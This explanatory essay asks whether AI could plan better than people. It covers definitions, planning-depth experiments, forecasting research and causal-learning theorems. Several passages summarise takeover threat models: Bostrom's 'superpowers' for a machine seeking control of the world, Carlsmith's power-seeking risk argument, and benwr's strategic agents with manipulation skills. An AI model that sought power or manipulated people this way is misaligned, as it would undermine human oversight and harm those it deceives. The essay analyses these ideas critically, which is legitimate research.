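# AI planning beyond human foresight: the argument, its conditions and the evidence

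## What the claim says

AI planning beyond human foresight is the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will predict the consequences of actions, and use those predictions to plan, better than any person or human organisation can. Philosophers who study the risks of AI have discussed it since at least 2014, and the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expects an AI to do his job better than he does. Sceptics respond that the world is too unpredictable for such foresight to be very useful. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since "better at planning" can mean making better predictions, getting better results, or beating people who have their own AI tools.

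A single business decision can illustrate the terms. Suppose a firm that makes coffee machines is considering selling them at a loss to win market share. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, use selling at a loss as an example of a decision an AI adviser could explain to a human boss. The low price costs the firm $10 million in the first year. If its main rival then leaves the market, the firm earns an extra $30 million over the next two years. If the rival matches the price, the firm loses another $10 million. If p is the chance that the rival leaves, the expected gain in millions of dollars is −10 + 30p − 10(1 − p) = 40p − 20. The price cut is therefore expected to make money only if the rival is more likely than not to leave.

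A *plan* is a course of action that someone chooses for its predicted consequences, and it may have branches. For example, the firm could decide in advance to put the price back up as soon as the rival matches the cut, which saves the second $10 million. The expected gain becomes 30p − 10, so the cut now pays at any p above one in three.

*Planning depth* is the number of successive steps of action and consequence that the planner considers before acting. The coffee firm considers four: it cuts the price, buyers switch, the rival responds, and the firm responds to the rival. The *planning horizon* is how far into the future those consequences reach, which for the coffee firm is three years. Depth and horizon vary separately. A saver who buys a thirty-year bond and plans to hold it to maturity has a depth of one step and a horizon of thirty years. A chess player who works through ten moves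 and the reply to each has a depth of twenty steps, though the game may end within a few hours.

The rival's response is a consequence of a consequence, and it can spoil a plan that looks sound one step earlier. If the rival learns that the firm will give in once matched, it has a strong reason to match. Then p falls, perhaps below the one in three that the branched plan needs. "Higher-order planning" is a descriptive label, with no settled technical definition, for planning that considers consequences of consequences, including how other agents will respond. A related term is "strategic competence", which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes from skill at technical problems and describes as the ability to anticipate others' responses, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when first actions fail.

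To estimate p, the firm needs some idea of how the market behaves. A *world model* is an internal model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. A planner can run it repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in, to predict where a sequence of actions leads. *Search* means generating and comparing such sequences before choosing one. The number of sequences grows quickly. If the firm and its rival alternate turns, with three options per turn, there are 81 possible sequences after four turns and 59,049 after ten. A computer can easily compare that many, far more than a board could discuss, but its ranking can be no better than the world model's predictions of where each sequence ends.

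### Who has made the forecast

The best-known early version is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named six "superpowers" that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world. Five are skills such as hacking and technology research. The sixth is "strategizing", and *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), a paper on engineering requirements for such machines, repeats most of what he included in it: strategic planning, forecasting, and analysis that raises the chance of reaching distant goals. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 8*, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could out-plan any single government or company could still fail to qualify. The notes also quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in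 intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's side compares a supercomputer and a human to a human and a mouse; Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires much less, describing systems with three properties. "Advanced capability" means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. "Agentic planning" means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game to plan its moves, meets that condition, but a language model that writes a business plan on request meets it only if it selects the text to promote an objective. "Strategic awareness" means that the system plans with models that can predict,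 about as well as people can, such things as what would happen if it had access to more computing power.

Carlsmith's conditions require foresight only about as good as people's. A system that broke into computers better than anyone alive, and understood politics as well as a competent civil servant, would meet them all. His 2021 estimate of about 65 per cent that such systems would be feasible before 2070 is therefore not a forecast of superhuman foresight, and his argument about the dangers of AI does not depend on one.

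The most direct statement of the forecast came in 2025, in a forum essay by a writer who posts as benwr. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes "strategically superhuman AI agents" as the milestone to watch, and defines them as agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. At present, in benwr's view, such action takes at least these skills:

- accurate modelling and prediction of the world in some broad domain, above all of individual people and groups;
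- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- robust planning and acquisition of resources on the scale of years, with fluid adjustment as situations change.

An agent might meet this definition largely through social skill, which has no necessary link with foresight, or through wealth. When a commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop would achieve little, benwr replied that the definition concerns action in a real situation, and that an agent without the resources to rival the most capable human groups does not meet it. Watching for agents that do meet it is sensible if the worry is loss of control, but the definition mixes an agent's foresight with its resources.

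Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the forecast in commercial terms. *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (Cowen, 2025) excerpts an interview in which he said he wanted OpenAI to be "the first big company run by an AI CEO" and that an AI doing his job much better than he does "clearly will happen someday". He went further in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, according to JawaPos' *Sam Altman Prediksi Era Baru Korporasi* (2026), a newspaper report based on one in *Fortune*. By July he expected the change to be slower because people trust other people more readily than AI. Altman did not single out foresight in any of these remarks, and an AI could be a better chief executive for other reasons, such as having sharper judgment or needing no sleep.

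The main critics dispute different parts of the idea. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that extra cognitive skill brings smaller and smaller gains as the time horizon lengthens. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg question whether AI can reason about causes. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, cites their 2024 paper for that limitation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

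### Better forecasts, better plans, and winning

These authors are arguing over at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The *forecast claim* is that AI judges the outcomes of given options more accurately than people who have the same information. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tests this claim. It defines strategic foresight as the ability to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes accurately before they unfold. In its tournament, managers, investors and language models ranked live crowdfunding projects by how much money they expected each to raise. Several models ranked the projects more accurately than the people did. The models did not have to think of products, set prices or run campaigns.

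The *plan claim* is that AI chooses and carries out plans that achieve more than those of the best human teams with the same resources. Holding resources equal avoids a problem with benwr's definition, under which an agent can seem wise just because it has more resources. The claim follows Carlsmith in counting only plans that are carried out.

The coffee firm shows how the forecast claim can hold while the plan claim fails. Suppose the managers put p, the chance that the rival leaves, at 0.6 and an AI correctly puts it at 0.4. The managers expect the simple price cut to gain $4 million, while the AI correctly expects it to lose $4 million and advises against it. But the branched version, in which the firm retreats once the rival matches the cut, is worth $2 million when p is 0.4, provided the rival does not learn of the retreat in advance. If nobody listed that version, an AI that only scores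 the plans it is given will not find it. Another AI might find it but take eight months to notice that the rival has matched the price, by which time most of the saving from retreating is lost. In both cases the AI's forecasts are excellent, but the firm does worse than a decent human team could have done.

The *dominance claim* is that an AI which plans better than people would still beat people who use AI tools for shorter tasks. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Suppose an AI-run coffee company out-earns the best human-run company by $5 million a year when the humans work unaided, which makes the plan claim true. The human-run company then hires AI engineers who make the machine cheaper and AI analysts who supply the correct p. If most of the $5 million came from engineering and analysis,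 the gap may close to almost nothing, even though the human board plans no better than before.

Commenters raised much the same point against benwr. If AI tools make human groups stronger, the standard for a "superhuman" agent keeps rising, and an AI may never meet it however capable it becomes. In reply, benwr agreed that the standard moves but did not expect this to save people, because an AI agent can adopt most of the tools and methods that help humans (brain–computer interfaces would be an exception). That reply is fair, but it shows only that both sides can have most of the same tools and methods. Whether the AI then wins depends on how much long-range planning adds once both sides have them, and benwr did not estimate this.

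### Plans that people cannot check

Some discussions add that the AI's plans would be beyond human understanding. An *opaque plan* is one whose merit people cannot check by following the reasons for it. Barak and Edelman illustrate this with chess. An engine gives up its queen because it has a good countermove to every possible reply, and to every reply after that, so the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves. The AI chief executive they imagine plans in the same way. Its strategy makes no steady progress on any measure the board can understand, and it succeeds only if the firm follows it to the end.

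None of the three claims requires a plan that humans cannot understand. The branched price cut beats the simple one, for example, and anyone can confirm this by hand. Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, a theme of theoretical computer science that Barak and Edelman invoke. They point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover and that universities now teach it to undergraduates. An AI could in principle out-plan every human team for decades with proposals that each fit on two pages. Difficulty is also no evidence that a plan is good, since a tree of 59,049 sequences is equally hard to follow whether its model of the rival is right or wrong.

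Opacity mainly affects whether anyone would let the AI proceed. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would follow such a plan blindly. But *Can AI Do Strategy?* suggests that organisations may grant an AI discretion if its performance can be verified, however it reaches its decisions. That works for choices made often enough to build up a record. Companies make their largest strategic bets rarely, so that record would take a long time to build.

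### Foresight and its look-alikes

An AI-run firm could also win its price war without looking any further ahead than its rival. It might act faster, changing its prices every hour while the rival's board meets once a month. It might know more, having read every supplier's catalogue and every published account in the trade. Or it might run four hundred copies of itself and bargain with four hundred suppliers at once. Someone who saw only the final accounts could easily attribute the win to better foresight.

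Bostrom drew similar distinctions between speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence. Barak and Edelman liken speed to the clock rate of a processor and collective superintelligence to massive parallel computing, and they complain that nobody has defined quality well. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. This ratio compares components, though, and doesn't measure how many steps ahead the whole system can usefully look.

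Speed is the hardest of these advantages to separate from foresight, because a planner can use it to search more. An engine that examines a million positions while its opponent examines ten looks further ahead because it is faster. One practical check is to give a human team more time, such as a month where the machine took an hour. If the team arrives at an equally good plan, the machine's advantage was speed, but if it never does, something other than speed contributed.

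Wider knowledge is easier to deal with, since a test can give both sides the same file, as the forecast claim requires. Copies are harder, because the plan claim compares teams with equal resources and it is unclear how many running copies of a program equal one employee. Money is probably the least bad common measure, but it doesn't remove the AI's advantage in numbers. If a copy costs a dollar an hour, the same budget pays for far more copies than employees.

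Large-scale harm does not prove foresight either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an error can have large consequences without any planning against human opposition.

### The argument in five premises

With speed, knowledge and copies set aside, the case for AI planning beyond human foresight rests on five premises.

1. **Human planning stops short of what is possible.** If people and their organisations already get most of what foresight can give, a machine has no room to do better. The gap must lie in foresight itself, and not only in human laziness or office politics, which a better-run human firm could cure.
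2. **Machines can learn what actions cause.** Records may show that firms which cut prices tend to grow. It does not follow that cutting prices would make this firm grow, because the firms that could afford discounts may have been growing already. A planner has to predict the result of an *intervention*, an action that sets a variable such as the price to a chosen value, and merely observing prices and sales may not reveal it.
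3. **Machines can search further with that knowledge.** A model that predicts next month's sales well may predict the tenth step of a price war badly, since each step starts from the errors of the one before. Extra search helps only as far as the model remains good enough to tell better sequences from worse ones.
4. **Machines can learn and sustain plans over long periods.** A chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result. A three-year price war yields one result in three years, and the planner has to keep to its purpose in the meantime while *replanning*, that is, revising the plan as its results come in.
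5. **The world rewards the extra foresight.** If the rival's decision turns on an illness in the founder's family, a planner that looks ten steps ahead does no better than one that looks two.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about one in three. But they are not independent, since a better grasp of causes makes deeper search more valuable. The usual remedy is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, as Carlsmith does with the six premises of his argument about catastrophe.

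The three claims depend on this list to different degrees. The forecast claim can hold with few of the premises, because ranking ventures without intervening in them may require only skill at recognizing patterns, not knowledge of what an intervention would do or the ability to sustain a long plan. The plan claim needs every premise if foresight is to be the reason the AI does better. The dominance claim needs a stronger version of the last premise, that the world keeps rewarding foresight even after the human side has gained all it can from short-range AI tools.

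## How far ahead people plan

The first premise is that human planning stops short of what is possible. Psychologists have tested this most precisely in board games, where a computer can often work out how good each move was. People in these experiments look a few steps ahead and make avoidable mistakes. It is harder to draw conclusions about business or politics, because nobody knows what the best move would have been.

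### Searching a tree of options

Cognitive scientists usually describe planning as search through a decision tree, in which each point is a situation and each branch is an action leading to another. With K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K<sup>N</sup> sequences of actions, so a person can follow only a small part of it. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews what psychologists know about how people choose that part.

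The coffee firm's price cut illustrates the process. A manager first *expands* the tree by imagining two options, cutting the price or keeping it. She can't follow either to its end, so she *evaluates* each result roughly from familiar features such as market share and cash in the bank. Then she expands the option that looks better, say the price cut, by imagining how the rival would reply. If the most damaging reply makes the cut look worse than keeping the price, she goes back and explores the other branch. She also *prunes*, dropping branches whose rough value is low. Finally she *stops*, ideally when further thought is unlikely to change her choice. People seem to have some sense of when to stop. Russek and colleagues (2025) found that chess players think longer in positions where more computation improves the move.

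People also save effort by searching less or not at all. They repeat actions that have worked before, split a long problem into smaller ones, or think a few steps ahead and then rely on a habitual sense of how good the resulting situation is. These shortcuts make planning manageable, but people using any of them can miss the best plan.

Researchers cannot observe the tree a person searches, so they write a program that searches in roughly this way, adjust its settings until its choices resemble the person's, and use the program's search depth as an estimate of the person's. The estimate depends on the program searching roughly as the person does.

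### How deep people search in games

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) examines planning in a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for players to search exhaustively. The team's program predicted about 41 per cent of the moves that 40 people made against each other, well above chance. It matched individuals best when it planned four to six steps ahead, counting both sides' moves, which is two or three of a player's own. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models search less deeply than people in the same game.

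The estimate of four to six steps may be too high. Players themselves reported looking less far ahead, earlier studies found lower numbers, and the estimate falls if the program stops searching once its choice has settled. The later steps are also vaguer than the first few. It is more certain that people plan further ahead with practice. Thirty people who played over five sessions came to search about one step deeper, and their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A 90-point lead makes a player roughly a 63 to 37 favourite. By the program's estimate, 36 of those points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer lapses of attention. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also grew with experience and lapses became rarer.

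People new to a game look less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all unfamiliar to the players. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged who was likely to win. A model that simulated about six quick games, with each player looking one step ahead, accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their judgements. A more expert model that searched about five steps ahead accounted for 65 per cent. In the study's 2025 preprint, a three-step version of the simple model also fitted slightly worse than the one-step version. A firm entering a market for the first time may be closer to these novices than to a practised player, though no experiment has tested this.

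Pruning can go wrong in a predictable way. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen, with each move bringing a gain or a loss. The volunteers planned up to eight moves, which allows 256 sequences. Some moves carried a large loss, which was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third, and the next move could bring a gain of 140. In the first group, a route that avoided the large loss was always equally good, so volunteers could ignore everything beyond the loss without lowering their total. In the third group, ignoring those moves lowered the total a lot. The volunteers tended to stop considering a sequence once it reached the large loss, and those in the third group did so about as readily as those in the first. An ordinary dislike of losses did not explain the result.

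When a problem had only three moves, the volunteers took a large loss to reach a larger gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. Similarly, a manager might accept a $10 million loss at the first step of a plan but overlook an equally good plan in which the loss comes at the third step.

### Search and recognition in chess

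Chess psychologists have long argued about whether strong players win by searching deeper or by recognising more. In 1946 Adriaan de Groot reported that stronger and weaker players, thinking aloud over a position, searched in much the same way, but that the stronger ones were better at rebuilding positions from memory. Chase and Simon later found that players rebuild legal positions better than scrambled ones, and proposed that they store familiar groups of pieces as single units.

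In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated de Groot's thinking-aloud task with 48 Swiss players at four skill levels. The masters searched to an average depth of 5.0 plies (a ply is one move by one side), against 2.9 for the weakest group. But they examined about 58 positions, almost the same number as players two levels below them, and considered half as many first moves. One of those lower-ranked players searched the deepest line, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that this player didn't know when to stop, perhaps because he couldn't judge the positions he was reaching.

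The position in that experiment may have been too easy to show how deeply masters can search. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) set more complex problems and found that strong masters searched much more and much deeper than weaker players. Some measures were ten times higher than in earlier studies. Five plies was therefore the depth needed for one problem and is a poor estimate of the human maximum. Even so, the first premise is true at least in chess, where the computer Deep Blue defeated the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, and later engines are stronger still.

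### Forecasts of real affairs

World events are closer to strategy than board games are, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades testing how well people predict them. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, his 2005 book reported that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" and routinely do worse than ordinary people who follow the news. He later built teams for a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and in the process found people who forecast extremely well, whom he called superforecasters.

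According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge. They were also more open-minded and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams helped too. Most people, including many experts, therefore predict less accurately than other people can. This only compares humans with each other, though, and the best human teams may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

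The tournament's questions generally closed within months, so success in it is weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade. A simple calculation shows how skill can stop helping as the lead time grows. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one country in ten will have a coup within a given period. Someone who says 10 per cent for every country scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A more skilful forecaster knows which fifth of the countries have a 40 per cent risk and that the rest have a 2.5 per cent risk. She scores 0.0675. If she couldn't tell which countries would be in the risky fifth in a later period, her best forecast would be 10 per cent for all of them, and she would score 0.09, the same as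 the first forecaster.

Real forecasts over such periods are scarce. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review from the funder Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too vague to grade and rarely included probabilities.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It analysed forecasters' 1988 and 1997 estimates of the risk of certain events over 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose matters that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders.

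How far ahead expertise helps evidently depends on the subject. This is plausibly because a nuclear weapons programme needs years of construction that specialists can follow, whereas borders can move after a sudden political collapse, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up three years after the first round of forecasts. Such events are rare, so a few cases can also decide the comparison.

The tie between these specialists and the generalists doesn't show whether better prediction was possible. The specialists might have missed signs that were available in 1988 and that a better forecaster could have used, or the outcome might have depended on accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

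### Which humans to compare with

Planning by AI should be measured against what people can do together with tools and written records, not against one person working from memory. The coffee firm's board can list all 81 sequences of a four-turn price war on a spreadsheet. Analysts can simulate the market under different assumptions, and a written plan can stay in use after the person who devised it leaves.

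Organisations also store the results of past search. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) estimates from 76,562 games that chess masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. It calls this knowledge "compiled search", because many players worked it out over decades and a newcomer can learn it without repeating the work. A master who follows a prepared opening uses more foresight than any one player could produce at the board. Engineering standards and military doctrine arguably give the people who follow them the same advantage.

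Governments have tried to organise forecasting in a similar way. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a British tournament in which civil servants, intelligence staff, diplomats and academics post forecasts anonymously and comment on each other's reasoning. It is meant to improve intelligence analysis, especially long-range forecasts on subjects that get less attention during a crisis. Anonymity may also help, because it makes it less risky for a junior analyst to disagree with a senior one.

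But an organisation can also act on less information than its members have. Suppose a salesperson at the coffee firm learns that the rival has borrowed enough money to survive a long price war. The news has to pass through four managers who all support the price cut, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, so it has a 41 per cent chance of reaching the board. If it doesn't, the board may go on believing that the rival has a 60 per cent chance of leaving the market, even though the salesperson has good reason to put the chance at 40 per cent. More search on the spreadsheet would not correct the board's estimate.

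The right human standard therefore depends on the claim. In the forecast claim, both sides have the same information, so the AI should be compared with a trained team that pools its members' estimates. In the plan claim, the AI is compared with the best human teams on an equal budget, which should cover ordinary software and enough time to use it. An existing company, including its internal politics, is the right standard for judging whether AI would outperform the firms we have. But a win over such a company would not by itself support the first premise, because the AI might have won only because its reports were honest.

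### How much room is left

Individual planners have well-established limits, some of which remain when they have more time. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time the players searched about half a step deeper, but they didn't play measurably better. Judging by the program, they also overlooked more of the patterns on the board, which cancelled the benefit. Expertise is also narrow. Chassy and Gobet cite work by Bilalić and colleagues in which chess players did much worse in positions from openings they didn't play, so that a grandmaster outside her specialism performed like a master.

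A good organisation can compensate for many of an individual planner's limits. A colleague may notice a pattern that the planner missed, written records can replace memory, and a firm can hire a specialist for each kind of problem. An AI that only avoids the lapses of one tired person might therefore add little to a careful team.

Nobody knows how much more accurate such a team could become in strategic matters. A chess engine can show how far a grandmaster's move falls short of a better one, but no comparable tool exists for strategy. In the coup example, the skilful forecaster's remaining error of 0.0675 might be almost entirely due to chance, or a better reading of the evidence might halve it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The laboratory work doesn't settle the matter either. Kuperwajs and colleagues leave open whether its results hold in less constrained settings and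 how people account for others' knowledge and strategies when thinking many steps ahead, both of which matter a great deal in a price war.

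## Knowing what an action will cause

However far ahead a planner looks, each step depends on a belief about what an action will do. One theorem shows that a machine that learns only by watching cannot, in general, get all of these beliefs right. But machines can also read about experiments or run their own. Two other theorems imply that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must have acquired a good deal of causal knowledge. The evidence on whether today's language models are such agents is still mixed.

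### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *Association* is about what to expect after observing something, such as how often profits rise in towns where the coffee firm has cut its price. *Intervention* is about what would happen if the firm cut the price in a town of its choosing. Pearl writes an association as P(profits rise | cut) and an intervention as P(profits rise | do(cut)). A *counterfactual* is about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as whether profits in a town would have risen if the firm hadn't cut its price there.

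Suppose the firm looks back at 200 towns, half of which had growing demand for coffee machines. The table gives the number of towns where profits rose.

| Demand | Price cut | Price kept |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Shrinking | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All towns | 64 of 100 (64%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

Profits rose less often after a price cut in both the growing and the shrinking towns. In the bottom row, which combines all the towns, they rose more often after a cut, because managers mostly cut prices where demand was growing and profits tended to rise anyway. To estimate the effect of the cut itself, the firm should give growing and shrinking towns equal weight, since there are 100 of each. If it cut the price everywhere, profits would rise in 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 20 = 47.5 per cent of towns. If it kept the price everywhere, they would rise in 0.5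 × 90 + 0.5 × 35 = 62.5 per cent, so keeping the price is the better action even though the correlation favours a cut.

Counterfactual questions are harder still. Suppose the firm runs a trial in growing towns, choosing at random where to cut the price, and confirms that profits rise in 75 per cent of towns with the cut and 90 per cent without it. In one town with the cut, profits fell, and the firm wants to know whether they would have risen at the old price. Out of every 100 towns, profits would fall in 25 with the cut and in 10 without it. If those 10 are all among the 25, the cut caused the fall in 15 cases out of 25, or 60 per cent. If the two groups don't overlap, it caused the fall in all 25. The trial results are consistent with any figure from 60 to 100 per cent.

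A narrower answer requires a model of how the outcome came about. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes the usual method in three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions from what happened, action changes the chosen variable in the model, and prediction works out the new result. A planner choosing its next move mostly needs to know the effects of interventions. It needs counterfactuals to learn from its own past, which matters a lot when it has little experience to draw on, as with a firm that lost the only price war it has fought.

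### The limit on learning by watching

The calculation for the 200 towns assumed that demand was already growing when managers decided to cut prices. If instead the cuts came first and cheaper machines made demand grow, the firm shouldn't separate growing towns from shrinking ones, because growing demand is part of what a cut achieves. Profits would rise in 64 per cent of towns with a cut and 46 per cent without one, so the firm should cut after all. Both assumptions fit the same table. A thousand times as many records would make the percentages more precise, but they wouldn't help the firm work out which assumption is right.

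In 2022 Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that this is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns causal models, which specify how each variable depends on the others and on background conditions. For some models, the facts at one level determine the facts at a higher level, meaning that every other model that agrees with them at the lower level also agrees at the higher one. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem, the set of such models has measure zero. A model picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them, just as a random number between 0 and 1 would almost certainly not be exactly one half.

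A more powerful learning program doesn't remove the limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) explains that for almost any true causal model, there is a neural network that matches all the observational data perfectly but behaves differently from the true model under intervention. Training on those data alone gives no reason to prefer a network that predicts the effects of interventions correctly.

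The theorem still allows researchers to learn some effects from observation with the help of assumptions. They routinely use assumptions to narrow down the possible causal models, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that they sometimes justify these assumptions by expert knowledge. The coffee firm might need only one fact. If order books show that demand was already growing before the managers acted, the cuts did not create the growth. The firm can then trust the figures of 47.5 and 62.5 per cent, provided that nothing else influenced both the managers and the profits.

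### Reading about experiments

A language model trained only to predict text can still learn what actions cause, because much of that text is by people who intervened rather than only observed. Medical journals, for example, report what happened when doctors chose at random which patients received a drug. If a trade magazine reported a randomised trial of price cuts, a model could learn their effect from the article without running a trial itself. Text also contains background knowledge that helps to rule out false causal explanations, such as that managers tend to offer discounts where they can afford them.

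This only partly avoids the theorem's limits. The reports cover experiments that people chose to run and publish, and few companies publish their failed price wars. Applying a result to a new case requires causal knowledge too, since a price cut that works against one rival might fail against five. Text also contains many confident causal claims that nobody has tested, and a model has to learn which to discount.

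Some AI systems also act while learning. A program that writes code, runs it and learns from the errors is collecting data about interventions. But those data are mostly about code and contain little about coffee machines or rival firms.

### What an adaptable agent must know

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what an agent can learn from data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start instead with an agent that already performs well and work out what it must know. Their agent observes some features of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its *regret*, δ, is the best possible policy's average payoff minus its own.

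Someone then changes the environment by a *local intervention*, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a set amount, or by a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, if the agent still chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the true causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including variables it never observes. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model, whose errors are proportional to δ when δ is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

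An AI's choices can reveal causes. Suppose the coffee firm also sells beans, and its AI must decide whether to buy next year's supply at today's price. The firm is too small to affect the market, and it gains as much if the price rises as it loses if the price falls, so the AI should buy if the chance of a rise is above 50 per cent. In years without frost, that chance is known to be 30 per cent. A tester tells the AI that frost will strike with probability q, varies q, and finds that the AI starts buying when q passes 0.4. If x is the chance of a rise after frost, then 0.4x + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, so x is 0.8. The tester has found the effect of frost on the price by watching what the AI buys. The proof likewise finds mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

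Together with the hierarchy theorem, this result implies that if the training data leave the causal model undetermined, no method can reliably turn those data into an agent that copes with every local intervention. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding the agent for adapting does not help in that case. It gives the agent a reason to learn the causal model but not the information it needs.

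The theorem requires an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer to have only part of the causal model. The theorem also applies only when the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. A small purchase of beans meets that condition, but a price cut meant to drive out a rival does not. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions like the price cut. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims that extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

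### What a far-sighted agent must know

A plan is usually a series of actions, each changing the situation for the next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that act this way. In its framework, a goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A subgoal can take many actions to reach, so depth here is not quite the planning depth defined earlier. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

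Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a sales visit wins a contract with probability 0.4 and the agent must make 60 visits. Before the first visit, it must commit to winning either at most k contracts or more than k. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It should switch near k = 24, which is 40 per cent of 60, so an observer who sees where it switches can estimate the probability. An agent with a limited failure rate may switch slightly early or late, but it can't switch far from 24, because it would then be choosing goals it was much less likely to achieve.

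Now put P = 0.4 and a failure rate of 0.2 into the formula.

| Goal depth n | Largest possible error in P̂ |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.32 |
| 61 | 0.10 |
| 601 | 0.03 |
| 6,001 | 0.01 |

At depth 7, the estimate could be 0.7 when the true chance is 0.4, and an error that large could ruin a plan. Making the estimate ten times more accurate requires about a hundred times the depth. Even an agent that often fails must know its environment well if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error bound falls to 0.10 at a depth of 481.

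The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the failure rate is 0.2 and the depth is 61, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. So an agent could meet the theorem's standard and still badly misjudge a one-in-a-hundred chance that a price war leads to an antitrust case. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy that contains no information about the probabilities.

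They also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small artificial environments.

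The model the agent must contain covers what each action leads to, but it need not include the causal links between things that happen at the same time. An agent might correctly predict next month's sales and its rival's advertising that month after each of its own moves, without knowing which of the two drives the other. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent could pursue new goals in the same market but might fail if someone changed the market, for example by banning the advertising. The theorem implies only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

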